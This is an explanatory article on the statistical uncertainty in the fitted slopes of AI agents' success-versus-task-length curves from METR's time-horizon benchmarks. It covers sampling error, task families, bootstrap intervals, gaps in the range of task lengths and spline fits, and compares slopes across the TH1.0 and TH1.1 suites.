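# Statistical uncertainty in the fitted slopes of AI agents' capability curves

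## What does the steepness of a capability curve measure?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act, for example by running commands or editing files. A capability curve, or success curve, plots an agent's probability of success at a task against the time a skilled person needs for it (the human time), with time on a logarithmic axis. The curve is near 100% for tasks of a few seconds and falls towards zero for tasks that take people days. Its slope measures how abruptly it falls.

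People who study AI risk are interested in the slope because it seems to affect how much warning there will be before agents can do dangerous tasks reliably. If success drops steeply with task length, a small improvement may take an agent from nearly always failing at a dangerous task to nearly always succeeding. With a shallower slope, the same change should take many rounds of improvement, including a long period in which the agent succeeds only some of the time.

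Most of the public evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent's fitted curve crosses 50% success, measured by how long the task takes people. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, a misreading that Thomas Kwa corrected in a METR note of January 2026. The horizon shows where the curve falls, and the slope measures how steeply it falls.

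### How METR builds a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks, nearly all from three collections:

- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its tasks run from 1 minute to 30 hours. In a 9-minute one the agent has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation; in an 8-hour one it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.
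- RE-Bench has a handful of open-ended research problems in machine learning, all of which METR rates at 8 hours.

The original suite of March 2025, TH1.0, had 170 tasks, including 97 from HCAST and 7 from RE-Bench. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks: 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

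A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues preferred it to the ordinary mean because human times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and because it predicts agents' success better. For HCAST, METR pays professionals with relevant experience (about five years on average) to do the tasks while being timed, with bonuses for success and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks, because ordinary recording adds several seconds of overhead and some of these tasks take under two seconds. TH1.0 used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

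When a task has no usable human attempt, its human completion time is estimated rather than measured. TH1.0 had 21 such tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% for TH1.1. RE-Bench instead gave people a fixed eight hours and used their average score as the pass mark for agents.

Each agent then attempts each task several times, with the same tools the people had. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per agent and task; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps up to date, now reports six. A program scores each run as pass or fail. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a cut-off that represents human performance.

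Each agent then has one data point per task, consisting of the task's human time and the agent's share of passes. METR fits a separate curve to each agent's points by logistic regression, which finds the curve that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that solves one member will often solve the others. To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n.

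### The formula

The fitted curve is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where

- p is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task
- t is the human time of the task
- h is the agent's 50% horizon
- β is the slope
- ln is the natural logarithm
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) writes the same curve in a form that is easier to read: p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, are then p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. Doubling the task length halves these odds if β = 1 and quarters them if β = 2.

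The 80% horizon follows directly. At 80% success the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Setting (h/t)^β = 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

and, for any success rate p, the general form is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The ratio between the 80% and the 50% horizon therefore depends on β and on nothing else. This also means that METR's 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. The fit has two parameters for the whole curve, and Kwa's note of January 2026 points out an odd result: an agent that gets better at tasks it seldom solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes on hard tasks flatten the fitted curve everywhere.

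Another measure of steepness is the transition width, the number of doublings of task length over which success falls from 90% to 10%. The odds of success fall from 9 to 1/9 over that range, a factor of 81. Since ln 81 is 4.39 and ln 2 is 0.693, the width is 4.39/(0.693β), or about 6.3/β doublings. The table shows the width for three slopes and what each implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

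| Slope β | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | Transition width in doublings | 80% horizon of the two-hour agent | Task lengths at which it succeeds 90% and 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 1/10 | 10.6 | 12 minutes | 3 minutes and 78 hours |
| 1 | 1/4 | 6.3 | 30 minutes | 13 minutes and 18 hours |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3.2 | 1 hour | 40 minutes and 6 hours |

All three agents would appear at the same height on METR's best-known chart, which shows 50% horizons, but they would be very different to work with. On half-hour tasks, the first agent would fail about 30% of the time and the third about 6%.

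Fitted slopes so far lie towards the shallow end of the table. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. Zhao's fits to TH1.0 gave a β of 1.07 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, and β exceeded 1 for 15 of the 32 agents with usable data. On TH1.1, it exceeded 1 for only one agent in 20. In a METR research note (March 2026), Alexander Barry reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long, which corresponds to a β near 0.6. These are point estimates, and differences of this size between agents may be mostly noise.

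Slopes from different papers can be in different units. Here, β is the fall in the log-odds of success per unit of natural log time. Multiplying β by 0.693 gives the fall per doubling of task length, and multiplying it by 2.303 gives the fall per tenfold increase. Nguyen and Fithian use base-2 logarithms, so a curve with β = 1 has a slope of about 0.69 in their notation. The above formula for the 80% horizon holds only when the slope is in natural-log units.

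Using a logistic curve is a convention. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, treats the logistic as a convenient form rather than an account of how an agent's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. Fitting a different falling curve could give a different 80% horizon.

### From longer tasks to better agents

METR's fit compares one agent's results on tasks of different lengths. The worry about sudden capabilities involves comparing successively better agents on the same task. The assumption that all agents share the same β connects the two comparisons.

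Under that assumption, the log-odds of success are β ln h − β ln t for every agent. If t is fixed, the log-odds rise by β for each unit increase in ln h, exactly as fast as they fall with ln t when the agent is fixed. The curve of success against horizon is therefore the mirror image of the curve of success against task length, and it has the same width. With β = 1, the horizon must double 6.3 times for success on tasks of any given length to rise from 10% to 90%. One doubling raises success from 50% to 60% if β is 0.6, to 67% if β is 1, and to 80% if β is 2.

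Nguyen and Fithian draw this second kind of curve. For each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours, they plot agents' estimated success against release date, on a log-odds scale. With a shared slope β and METR's straight-line relation between log-odds and log time, the seven curves are parallel. The curves for one-hour and four-hour tasks are β ln 4 apart, which is about 1.4 when β is 1.

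The shared slope has decent support as a working assumption. METR's standard fit gives each agent its own β. Barry compared this with a common β by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. The common slope predicted best of all the methods he tried. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the common slope beat separate slopes on all but one of twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Barry explains that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds noise that outweighs the benefit. This is a reason to prefer the common slope when data are scarce, but the true slopes may still differ.

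If the slopes of two agents' curves differ, the agent with the longer horizon may not do better on shorter tasks. Suppose one agent has a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, and its successor has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. Success on 15-minute tasks rises from 80% to 84%, whereas it would have risen to 94% if the slope had stayed the same. On one-minute tasks, success falls slightly, from 98% to 96%.

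### Three meanings of "sharp"

A steep curve does not necessarily mean that the capability will arrive suddenly. The two are easily confused, partly because "sharp" can refer to at least three different properties.

A single agent is sharp in task length if its success rate drops from 90% to 10% within a narrow range of human completion times. The slope β measures this sharpness directly, but only for the agent's average curve, because Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as the expected success over all tasks of a given length.

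How sharply success rises with ability is a property of a single task. When the rise is sharp, agents below a certain level almost never solve the task, and agents a little above that level almost always do. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind much educational testing, gives each test question a difficulty parameter and a discrimination parameter. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human completion times from AI performance, defines discrimination as how strongly a task separates AI models of different capability. METR's fit has no such parameter for each task. Kwa and colleagues explain that they use one slope per agent, rather than the one slope per task of the standard two-parameter model, to keep the number of parameters down when there are many more tasks than agents. A curve averaged over tasks can be flatter than the curves of the individual tasks. METR reports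 on its page that a GPT-5 agent always solves about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solves another third.

Most people would call a capability's arrival sudden if success at something dangerous went from rare to routine within a few months. How long that takes depends on β and on how quickly horizons grow. If horizons double every D days, the success rate takes about 6.3D/β days to rise from 10% to 90%. METR's January 2026 release gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, and 89 days if the trend starts in 2024. With β = 1, the rise takes about three years and five months at the slower rate and about a year and a half at the faster one. With β = 2, it takes 20 months at the slower rate, which is nearly as short as with the faster rate and β = 1. New agents arrive as separate releases, so a large jump in horizon between two of them would make part of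 the rise happen in a single day.

The estimate of β does not use release dates. To predict a date from the slope, or how much warning there will be, one also needs a forecast of horizon growth, which has its own uncertainty.

### Threshold and graded models of risk

Arguments about AI danger often rest on one of two models. In a threshold model, the danger is negligible below some level of capability and large above it. In a graded model, the danger rises steadily with capability. If the threshold model is right, the main task is to find the level and either stop short of it or have safeguards ready, and harmlessness below that level is weak evidence of safety above it. If the graded model is right, small harms should appear first, so developers and governments can adjust. Kwa and colleagues note that many frontier developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide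 which safeguards they need. Kwa and colleagues themselves treat a one-month horizon as a level to watch, because they could not rule out that an agent with such a horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm, even at 50% reliability.

The slope is evidence about how an agent's capability affects its success at particular tasks. The harm an agent might do also depends on how that success leads to harm, and METR's tasks contain no information about this. Even with a shallow slope, danger could have a threshold if harm begins only once an agent is reliable enough to complete a long operation. Danger could also grow gradually despite a steep slope, if many different tasks contribute to it and agents master them at different times.

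How success leads to harm can greatly affect when harm becomes likely. Suppose a harmful task has β = 1 and attempts are independent. If a person misusing the agent can try a hundred times and needs only one success, the chance of harm reaches 50% when the agent succeeds in just 0.7% of attempts. Its horizon is then about seven doublings below the task length. If the harm instead requires ten such tasks in a row without a failure, the agent must succeed 93% of the time at each, which puts its horizon nearly four doublings above the task length. The points at which harm becomes likely are therefore about eleven doublings apart, even though the slope is the same. Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred tries raise the chance of harm by less than they would if they were independent.

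## How precisely can a few hundred tasks fix the slope?

The calculations above treat β as known, but METR estimates it from one agent's passes and failures on 228 tasks. Another 228 tasks of the same kinds would give a somewhat different estimate. The size of this variation, called sampling error, determines whether β values of 0.6 for one agent and 0.8 for another are good evidence of a real difference, and how much anyone can conclude from a curve that looks shallow.

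### Which tasks reveal the slope

With x = ln t, the log-odds of success follow a straight line, a − βx, where a = β ln h. Fitting the curve means estimating both a and β. Fisher information measures how precisely a set of results can determine these unknowns. It is high when a small change in an unknown would make the observed results much less probable.

For a logistic curve, one run of a task with success probability p contributes p(1 − p) to the information about a, and p(1 − p)x² to the information about β. It also contributes p(1 − p)x to a cross term, because a change in a can partly imitate a change in β. Since both are unknown, the cross term reduces the information left for β:

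Σp(1 − p)x² − (Σp(1 − p)x)² / Σp(1 − p) = Σp(1 − p)(x − x̄)²

Here Σ means the sum over tasks, and x̄ is the average of x weighted by p(1 − p). The standard error of β is approximately one divided by the square root of this sum.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest for tasks at 50% success. The factor (x − x̄)² is zero at the center of the curve and grows with distance from it. When tasks lie evenly on both sides of the horizon, the center is the horizon itself. Every logistic curve with that horizon passes through 50% there, whatever its slope, so tasks near the horizon help to locate the curve but provide almost no information about its steepness. Very short tasks are also of little use, because the agent nearly always succeeds at them under any plausible slope.

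Two agents with a two-hour horizon would both succeed half the time on two-hour tasks, even if one had β = 1 and the other β = 0.6. On 7-second tasks they would succeed 99.9% and 98.5% of the time. The difference is much easier to see on 11-minute tasks (92% and 81%) and on 22-hour tasks (8% and 19%).

Multiplying the sum by β² gives the information relative to the size of the slope. Each task then contributes p(1 − p) times the square of its log-odds, so its contribution depends only on the agent's success rate on that task.

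| Success rate at the task | Contribution to relative information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 70% or 30% | 0.15 | 34% |
| 80% or 20% | 0.31 | 70% |
| 92% or 8% | 0.44 | 100% |
| 99% or 1% | 0.21 | 48% |
| 99.9% or 0.1% | 0.05 | 11% |

The best possible suite would therefore have half its tasks near 92% success and half near 8%. With n independent tasks, each attempted once, the relative standard error of β would be 1/√(0.44n), or about 1.5/√n. For 228 tasks this comes to 10%.

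No real suite can be this good for every agent, since the most informative task lengths depend on the agent's curve. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6, they are about 2 minutes and 109 hours, but METR's longest task takes 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that taking difficulty directly from human times gives up some of item response theory's tools for designing tests, including information functions for individual tasks. They suggest later versions of the method could use these tools.

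### An illustration

The figures in this example are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published source. Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly in log time from 1 second to 30 hours, roughly METR's range. An agent has β = 0.6 and a horizon in the middle of the suite, at about five and a half minutes. Its success rate falls from 97% on the shortest tasks to 3% on the longest. Each task contributes 0.29 on average, so the relative standard error is about 1.86/√n.

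The value of n depends on how much tasks in the same family duplicate each other. The table shows the two extremes for TH1.1, which has 79 families.

| | All 228 tasks independent | Only the 79 families independent |
|---|---|---|
| Relative standard error of β | 12% | 21% |
| 95% interval for β | 0.46 to 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Transition width in doublings | 8.5 to 14 | 7.5 to 18 |
| 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | 1/21 to 1/6 | 1/50 to 1/5 |

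A steeper curve would not help much. With β = 1 the two errors would be 13% and 22%.

METR's published horizon intervals offer a rough check on these figures. The standard error of ln h is 1/(β√Σp(1 − p)). In the illustration, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon therefore extends a factor of 1.8 in each direction if all tasks are independent, and a factor of 2.7 if only task families are independent. According to Barry's METR note, the actual intervals often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, which lies between these values. He considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in the results.

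The slopes of the best agents of 2026 are less certain than the slope in this illustration, which uses an agent in the middle of the suite's range of difficulty. The best agents have horizons of many hours, so few of the suite's tasks lie on the hard side of their curves.

One of Barry's checks shows how much a small change to the suite can move the slope of such an agent. He repeated the analysis without the 34 tasks whose text and solutions are public (1 from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all 5 from RE-Bench). The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. His figures imply that its 80% horizon fell from about 70 to about 51 minutes and that β rose about 10%, from 0.59 to 0.65. Barry attributes the high scores on the public tasks mainly to RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry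 takes the result as a sign that a few tasks can matter a lot.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

According to METR's page of current results, evaluating one agent takes about 1,000 runs. If these runs were independent, the error in the illustration would be only 6%. But tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for agents, and an agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs at a task all end the same way far more often than independent runs would.

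If two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then k runs give as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. The GPT-5 agent mentioned earlier always solves about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solves another third. If it solves the remaining third half the time, ρ is about 2/3. Six runs are then equivalent to 1.4 independent runs, and adding more runs can't raise that above 1.5. The six runs would reduce the errors in the illustration from 12% and 21% to about 10% and 18%. Going from six runs to a hundred would reduce them by only another 4% of their value, whereas doubling the number of independent tasks would reduce them by 29%.

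Adding runs takes computing time, but adding tasks is much more expensive because someone has to write each one and pay skilled people to attempt it. A variant of an existing task also adds less information about the slope than a new kind of task. Task families in TH1.1 contain between 1 and 20 tasks. The 66 SWAA tasks come from only five families (file selection, alert triage, request routing, code completion and arithmetic), so the shortest tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks would.

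A family of 16 tasks should count as one task if its members are copies of each other, and as 16 if they are unrelated. METR's weight of 1/√n is a compromise that counts the family as four. Nguyen and Fithian call this a heuristic, and one of their own statistical models instead estimates how much difficulty the members of a family have in common. The exact weights do not seem critical, since Barry found that dropping them changes horizons by less than 10%.

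### How METR calculates its intervals

The weights affect where the fitted curve lies, but they do not produce a margin of error. For this, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which builds many imaginary suites out of the real one:

1. Draw families at random from the suite, returning each to the pool after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original. Some families appear several times and others not at all.
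2. Within each of these families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of these tasks, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the result.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. Redrawing only the runs would capture just an agent's luck on a fixed set of tasks, so the interval would be far too narrow. Redrawing families approximates what would have happened if METR had written a different but similar suite.

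The intervals are wide. In Kwa's January 2026 note, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR does not appear to publish such intervals for β. Its results page reports 50% and 80% horizons and shows each agent's fitted curve without a bootstrapped interval. METR's January 2026 release gives intervals for doubling times. A reader cannot calculate an interval for β from separate intervals for the two horizons. The slope is ln 4 divided by ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon), and the errors in the two horizons are related because both come from the same fit. But each bootstrap fit produces a value of β along with the horizon, so anyone could use METR's released code and data to calculate the missing intervals.

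These intervals would still leave out errors in the tasks' human times, which the bootstrap keeps fixed, and faults in the fitting procedure, which it repeats on every resample. Until 3 March 2026, for example, METR's fit included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Barry reports that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%.

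### Do agents really differ in slope?

All agents attempt the same tasks, so the errors in their estimated horizons are related. If METR happens to have chosen easy tasks at some length, every agent's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues compared each agent's success at each task with the success its horizon predicts, and found that the differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between agents. Because the agents share some of their errors, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth trend of horizons than in any one agent's horizon.

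This also makes comparisons between two agents more precise than their separate intervals suggest. If the errors in two estimates are equally large and have a correlation of 0.38, the error in their difference is 1.1 times the error in either one, compared with 1.4 times if the errors were uncorrelated. Two agents can therefore differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. To measure the error in the difference properly, METR would have to apply the same resampled suites to both agents, but according to Barry it runs the bootstrap separately for each.

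For slopes, the benefit of testing agents on the same tasks depends on the agents having similar horizons. If a 10-minute task is unusually hard, the extra failures make the curve look steeper for an agent with a two-minute horizon, because the task is longer than its horizon. They make the curve look shallower for an agent with a two-hour horizon, because the task is shorter than its horizon. The errors in the two slopes then have opposite signs, so they add up when one slope is subtracted from the other.

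Even between similar agents, only large differences in slope would be detectable. With a correlation of 0.38 and the standard errors from the illustration, slopes of 0.6 and 0.8 are 1.2 to 2.1 standard errors apart.

The spread of published slopes is about what sampling error would produce. In the online post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton used METR's public code to fit slopes for 14 AI agents from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The slopes range from 0.71 to 1.13 in natural-log units, with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of about 14% of the mean. The formula gives an error of about the same size for 170 independent tasks, which is the best case for TH1.0, so the 14 agents could all have the same true slope.

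The evidence that slopes have changed over time is weak. In the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a commenter regressed METR's β values on release dates and found a trend among OpenAI's instruct models (p ≈ 0.04). Another participant doubted that the trend is consistent. The result covers one selected group of agents, and an ordinary regression treats their slopes as independent even though they were estimated from the same tasks.

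Tests of prediction provide better evidence, and they favor a shared slope. In his leave-one-family-out validation, Barry removed whole families because an agent's results on one member reveal too much about its results on the others. The shared slope predicted best by both squared error and likelihood.

He also tried intermediate versions, which pull each agent's slope part of the way towards the average. Predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger, and the strongest possible pull gives every agent the same slope.

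Barry's test may favor the shared slope a little. As he describes it, he removes only one agent's attempts at a family, so other agents' attempts at the same family can still influence the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian used a stricter test. They divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four, for all 26 agents at once. They compared shared and separate slopes on 12 measures, which combine four scores with three ways of weighting tasks. Separate slopes did better on only one, the score for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. This score depends only on where the curve crosses 50%, so it is a poor test of steepness.

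The agents' true slopes may still differ. Roughly, the shared slope predicts better whenever the real differences are smaller than the sampling error of a separate estimate. If that error is between 12% and 21%, the shared slope would predict better even if the true slopes varied with a standard deviation of 10%. With an average β of 0.8, most agents would then have slopes between 0.64 and 0.96, and their transition widths would range from about 10 doublings down to 6.6.

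Barry's intermediate versions somewhat narrow down the size of the real differences in slope. If those differences were as large as the sampling error, pulling each slope halfway to the average should have predicted best, but it did not. Smaller differences would be very hard to detect this way. If they were half as large as the sampling error, pulling the slopes toward the average by the ideal amount would improve on the shared slope only about a fifteenth as much as the shared slope improves on separate ones.

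A shared slope is also less precise than one would expect from the number of agents. Averaging 26 independent estimates would reduce the error by a factor of five, but the 26 agents all attempted the same 79 task families, and adding agents does not average out errors from the choice of tasks.

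## What do gaps in the range of task lengths do to the slope?

The error estimates in the previous section assume that tasks are spread evenly over the whole range of lengths, and that an agent's log-odds of success fall in a straight line against log time. If the line is straight, gaps in the suite only make β less precise. If it bends, the fit returns a single β that is roughly an average of the steepness at different lengths, weighted towards lengths with many tasks. A suite with a different mix of task lengths would therefore give a different β for the same agent.

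### Where the tasks are

The tasks in TH1.0 are unevenly distributed:

| Human time | Tasks in TH1.0 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | SWAA |
| 30 seconds to 1 minute | 0 | none |
| 1 minute to 1 hour, and 4 to 8 hours | 76 | HCAST |
| 1 to 4 hours | 14 | HCAST |
| 8 hours or more | 14 | 7 from HCAST, 7 from RE-Bench |

The suite averages about ten tasks per doubling of length, but has only seven per doubling between one and four hours. The RE-Bench tasks are all eight hours long. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, gives the count for one to four hours, and the figure of 76 is the remainder.

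Tasks are also scarce just above the SWAA range. Kwa and colleagues note that HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than 4 minutes, and that the gap limits how well they can measure horizons inside it. Success rates fall sharply across the gap. The original GPT-4 passed 98% of its SWAA runs but only 23% of its HCAST runs, and the corresponding rates for GPT-3.5 were 95% and 1%.

Part of this jump probably comes from a change in the kind of work. A SWAA task needs one answer to a simple prompt, whereas an HCAST task requires the agent to run commands in a computer environment, often over many steps. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-3 struggled even to write commands in the right format. The fit cannot separate this obstacle from task length, so the whole drop makes the fitted slope steeper. For an agent with a horizon of a minute or two, β mostly reflects the difference between the two collections.

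The slopes of the weakest agents depend entirely on SWAA. Kwa and colleagues could not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks because its context window is too short, so they entered scores of zero. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeats the analysis using only fully private HCAST tasks. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 succeeded at none of them, so they had no 50% horizon or slope.

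### The tasks between one and four hours

The 14 tasks between one and four hours became important because the horizons of the best agents passed through this range during 2025. *How to game the METR plot* shows how badly the curve can fit there, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's paper when the paper first appeared. This agent succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. Its fitted curve crosses 50% at 59 minutes, so it is too low for the shorter tasks and too high for the longer ones. For the shorter tasks, the curve falls outside the post's 95% interval for the observed success rate.

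On these 14 tasks alone, the agent's success rate falls from 60% to zero in about one doubling of task length. The curve fitted to the whole suite, with a typical β of 0.9, takes seven doublings to fall from 90% to 10%. Someone looking for a threshold in the agent's ability could conclude from the 14 tasks that there is one, and from the fitted curve that there isn't.

The cliff is weak evidence, since only six tasks lie between two and four hours. The post's author believes most are cybersecurity contests, and suspects AI developers avoided training on cybersecurity in early 2025 because of its potential for misuse. If so, the failures have more to do with topic than length. They could also be due to chance. With a 59-minute horizon and a β of 0.9, the curve predicts about 28% success on tasks of nearly three hours. If the agent either always passes or always fails each task, and the tasks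 are unrelated, it would fail all six about one time in seven. This would be more likely if the tasks were related.

The success rate on the other eight tasks is also uncertain. The post puts it at 60%, plus or minus 15 percentage points. But if the agent always passes or always fails each task, the 95% interval from eight tasks is about 34 points in each direction. Eight tasks are therefore too few to show whether the smooth curve is right.

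### Why the growth trend survives

In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, several people defended METR's main result, the exponential growth of horizons. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one and still found exponential growth. Another participant estimated each agent's horizon mainly from tasks of similar length, which widened the intervals but produced a similar trend. The post's author went further, giving every agent the same slope, 0.7, and calculating each horizon from the agent's average score alone, regardless of which tasks it had passed. The trend was again exponential.

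These checks support the trend but not the slope. One participant explained why the choice of curve matters so little. Suppose tasks are spread evenly in log time and extend well beyond the agent's horizon in both directions. An agent that passes every task below two hours and fails every task above it will have almost the same average score as an agent with a shallow logistic curve centered on two hours, because the second agent fails some of the shorter tasks but passes about as many of the longer ones. The average score therefore locates the horizon whether the curve is steep or shallow, and contains almost no information about the slope.

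The trend in 50% horizons is also much less sensitive to errors than comparisons of slopes are. Between GPT-2 and o3, the horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, or nearly 12 doublings, so an error of a factor of two in one horizon makes little difference. Fitted slopes mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.1, so an error of 20% or 30% is as large as most of the differences people might want to interpret. If a quirk of the suite makes every agent's horizon 50% too long, the growth rate stays the same, but if it makes every curve 20% too shallow, the shared slope is also 20% too shallow.

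The discussion also covered whether the apparent relationship between task length and success depends on SWAA. The post's author thought the relationship looked good only for tasks under a minute. A participant then fitted a straight line to the average success rate of all agents, with and without SWAA. Success fell by 7.2 percentage points per doubling of task length with SWAA and by 7.6 points without it. Removing SWAA lowered the share of variation that the line explained from 83% to about 51%, but an author of METR's paper replied that narrowing the range of lengths automatically lowers this share.

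This line is weak evidence about β because it averages over agents with very different horizons. If each agent's success rate fell all at once at a different task length, the average would still decline gradually. Barry's research note for METR provides a better check. It fits each agent separately and reports that dropping SWAA changes horizons by less than 10%.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

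To find out where the line bends, Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a flexible curve. In their first version, the log-odds that agent j succeeds at a task of human time t are

α_j − β f(log₂ t)

where

- α_j is the ability of agent j
- β is a slope shared by all agents
- f is a function that converts human time into difficulty for AI.

METR's formula with a shared slope is the special case in which f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of several cubic pieces that can become steeper or flatter but never turns downwards. All 26 agents share the same f, so the data on every agent help determine its shape.

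The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In their plots of success over time, the curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together, whereas with a straight line they are well apart.

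A single β averages over this flat stretch and the steeper parts around it. Nguyen and Fithian fix the two ends of f so that its average steepness over the whole range is 1. The range from 1 second to 30 hours covers 16.7 doublings, of which 3.9 lie between 2 and 30 minutes. If f were completely flat there, it would be about 30% steeper than average everywhere else. With β = 1 in natural-log units, the transition from 90% to 10% success would then take 8.8 doublings for an agent whose transition includes the whole flat stretch, and 4.9 doublings for an agent whose transition lies entirely above or below it. A straight line with the same overall slope gives both agents 6.3 doublings. The actual difference between the agents is smaller because the stretch is not completely flat.

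Their second version also estimates a difficulty for each task from the results of all agents, and f describes the average difficulty at each length. The flat stretch appears here too, with 2-minute and 30-minute tasks about equally difficult on average, although individual tasks vary.

On held-out task families, both versions predict better than the straight line by all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Much of the improvement comes from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For some of these agents, the new 50% horizon falls outside METR's original 95% interval. For most individual agents, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence comes from adding up the improvements across agents. This may be why METR found no benefit from splines earlier, when it fitted a separate one to each agent.

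The spline and the straight line nearly coincide for the strongest agents. These agents pass most tasks under half an hour, so the shape of f there has little effect on their curves. The flat stretch mainly complicates comparisons between generations. If a GPT-4-era agent's β differs from a 2026 agent's, part of the difference may come from the task lengths at which each agent's success declines.

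The cause of the flat stretch is unclear, but it may be the time people spend on things other than the problem itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead varies between tasks for reasons unrelated to difficulty, human time will be a poor guide to difficulty in this range. A constant overhead would instead make the curve look steeper, because easy and hard tasks would fall within a narrower range of times.

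The flat stretch could also be specific to METR's tasks. Leaving out whole families guards against a result that depends on one family, but the families used for testing still come from the same suite. Another suite might have its flat stretch elsewhere or not have one. METR also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the shape beyond that length is unknown.

### The same agents on two suites

METR's move from TH1.0 to TH1.1 shows directly how much β depends on the suite. METR kept 155 tasks, removed 15 and added 73. Zhao fitted curves to the data from both suites, and four of the strongest agents appear in both. The table converts his results into slopes and transition widths.

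| Agent | β on TH1.0 | β on TH1.1 | Change in β | Width in doublings, TH1.0 | Width in doublings, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 0.90 | −15% | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.11 | 0.79 | −28% | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −20% | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 0.87 | −2% | 7.2 | 7.3 |

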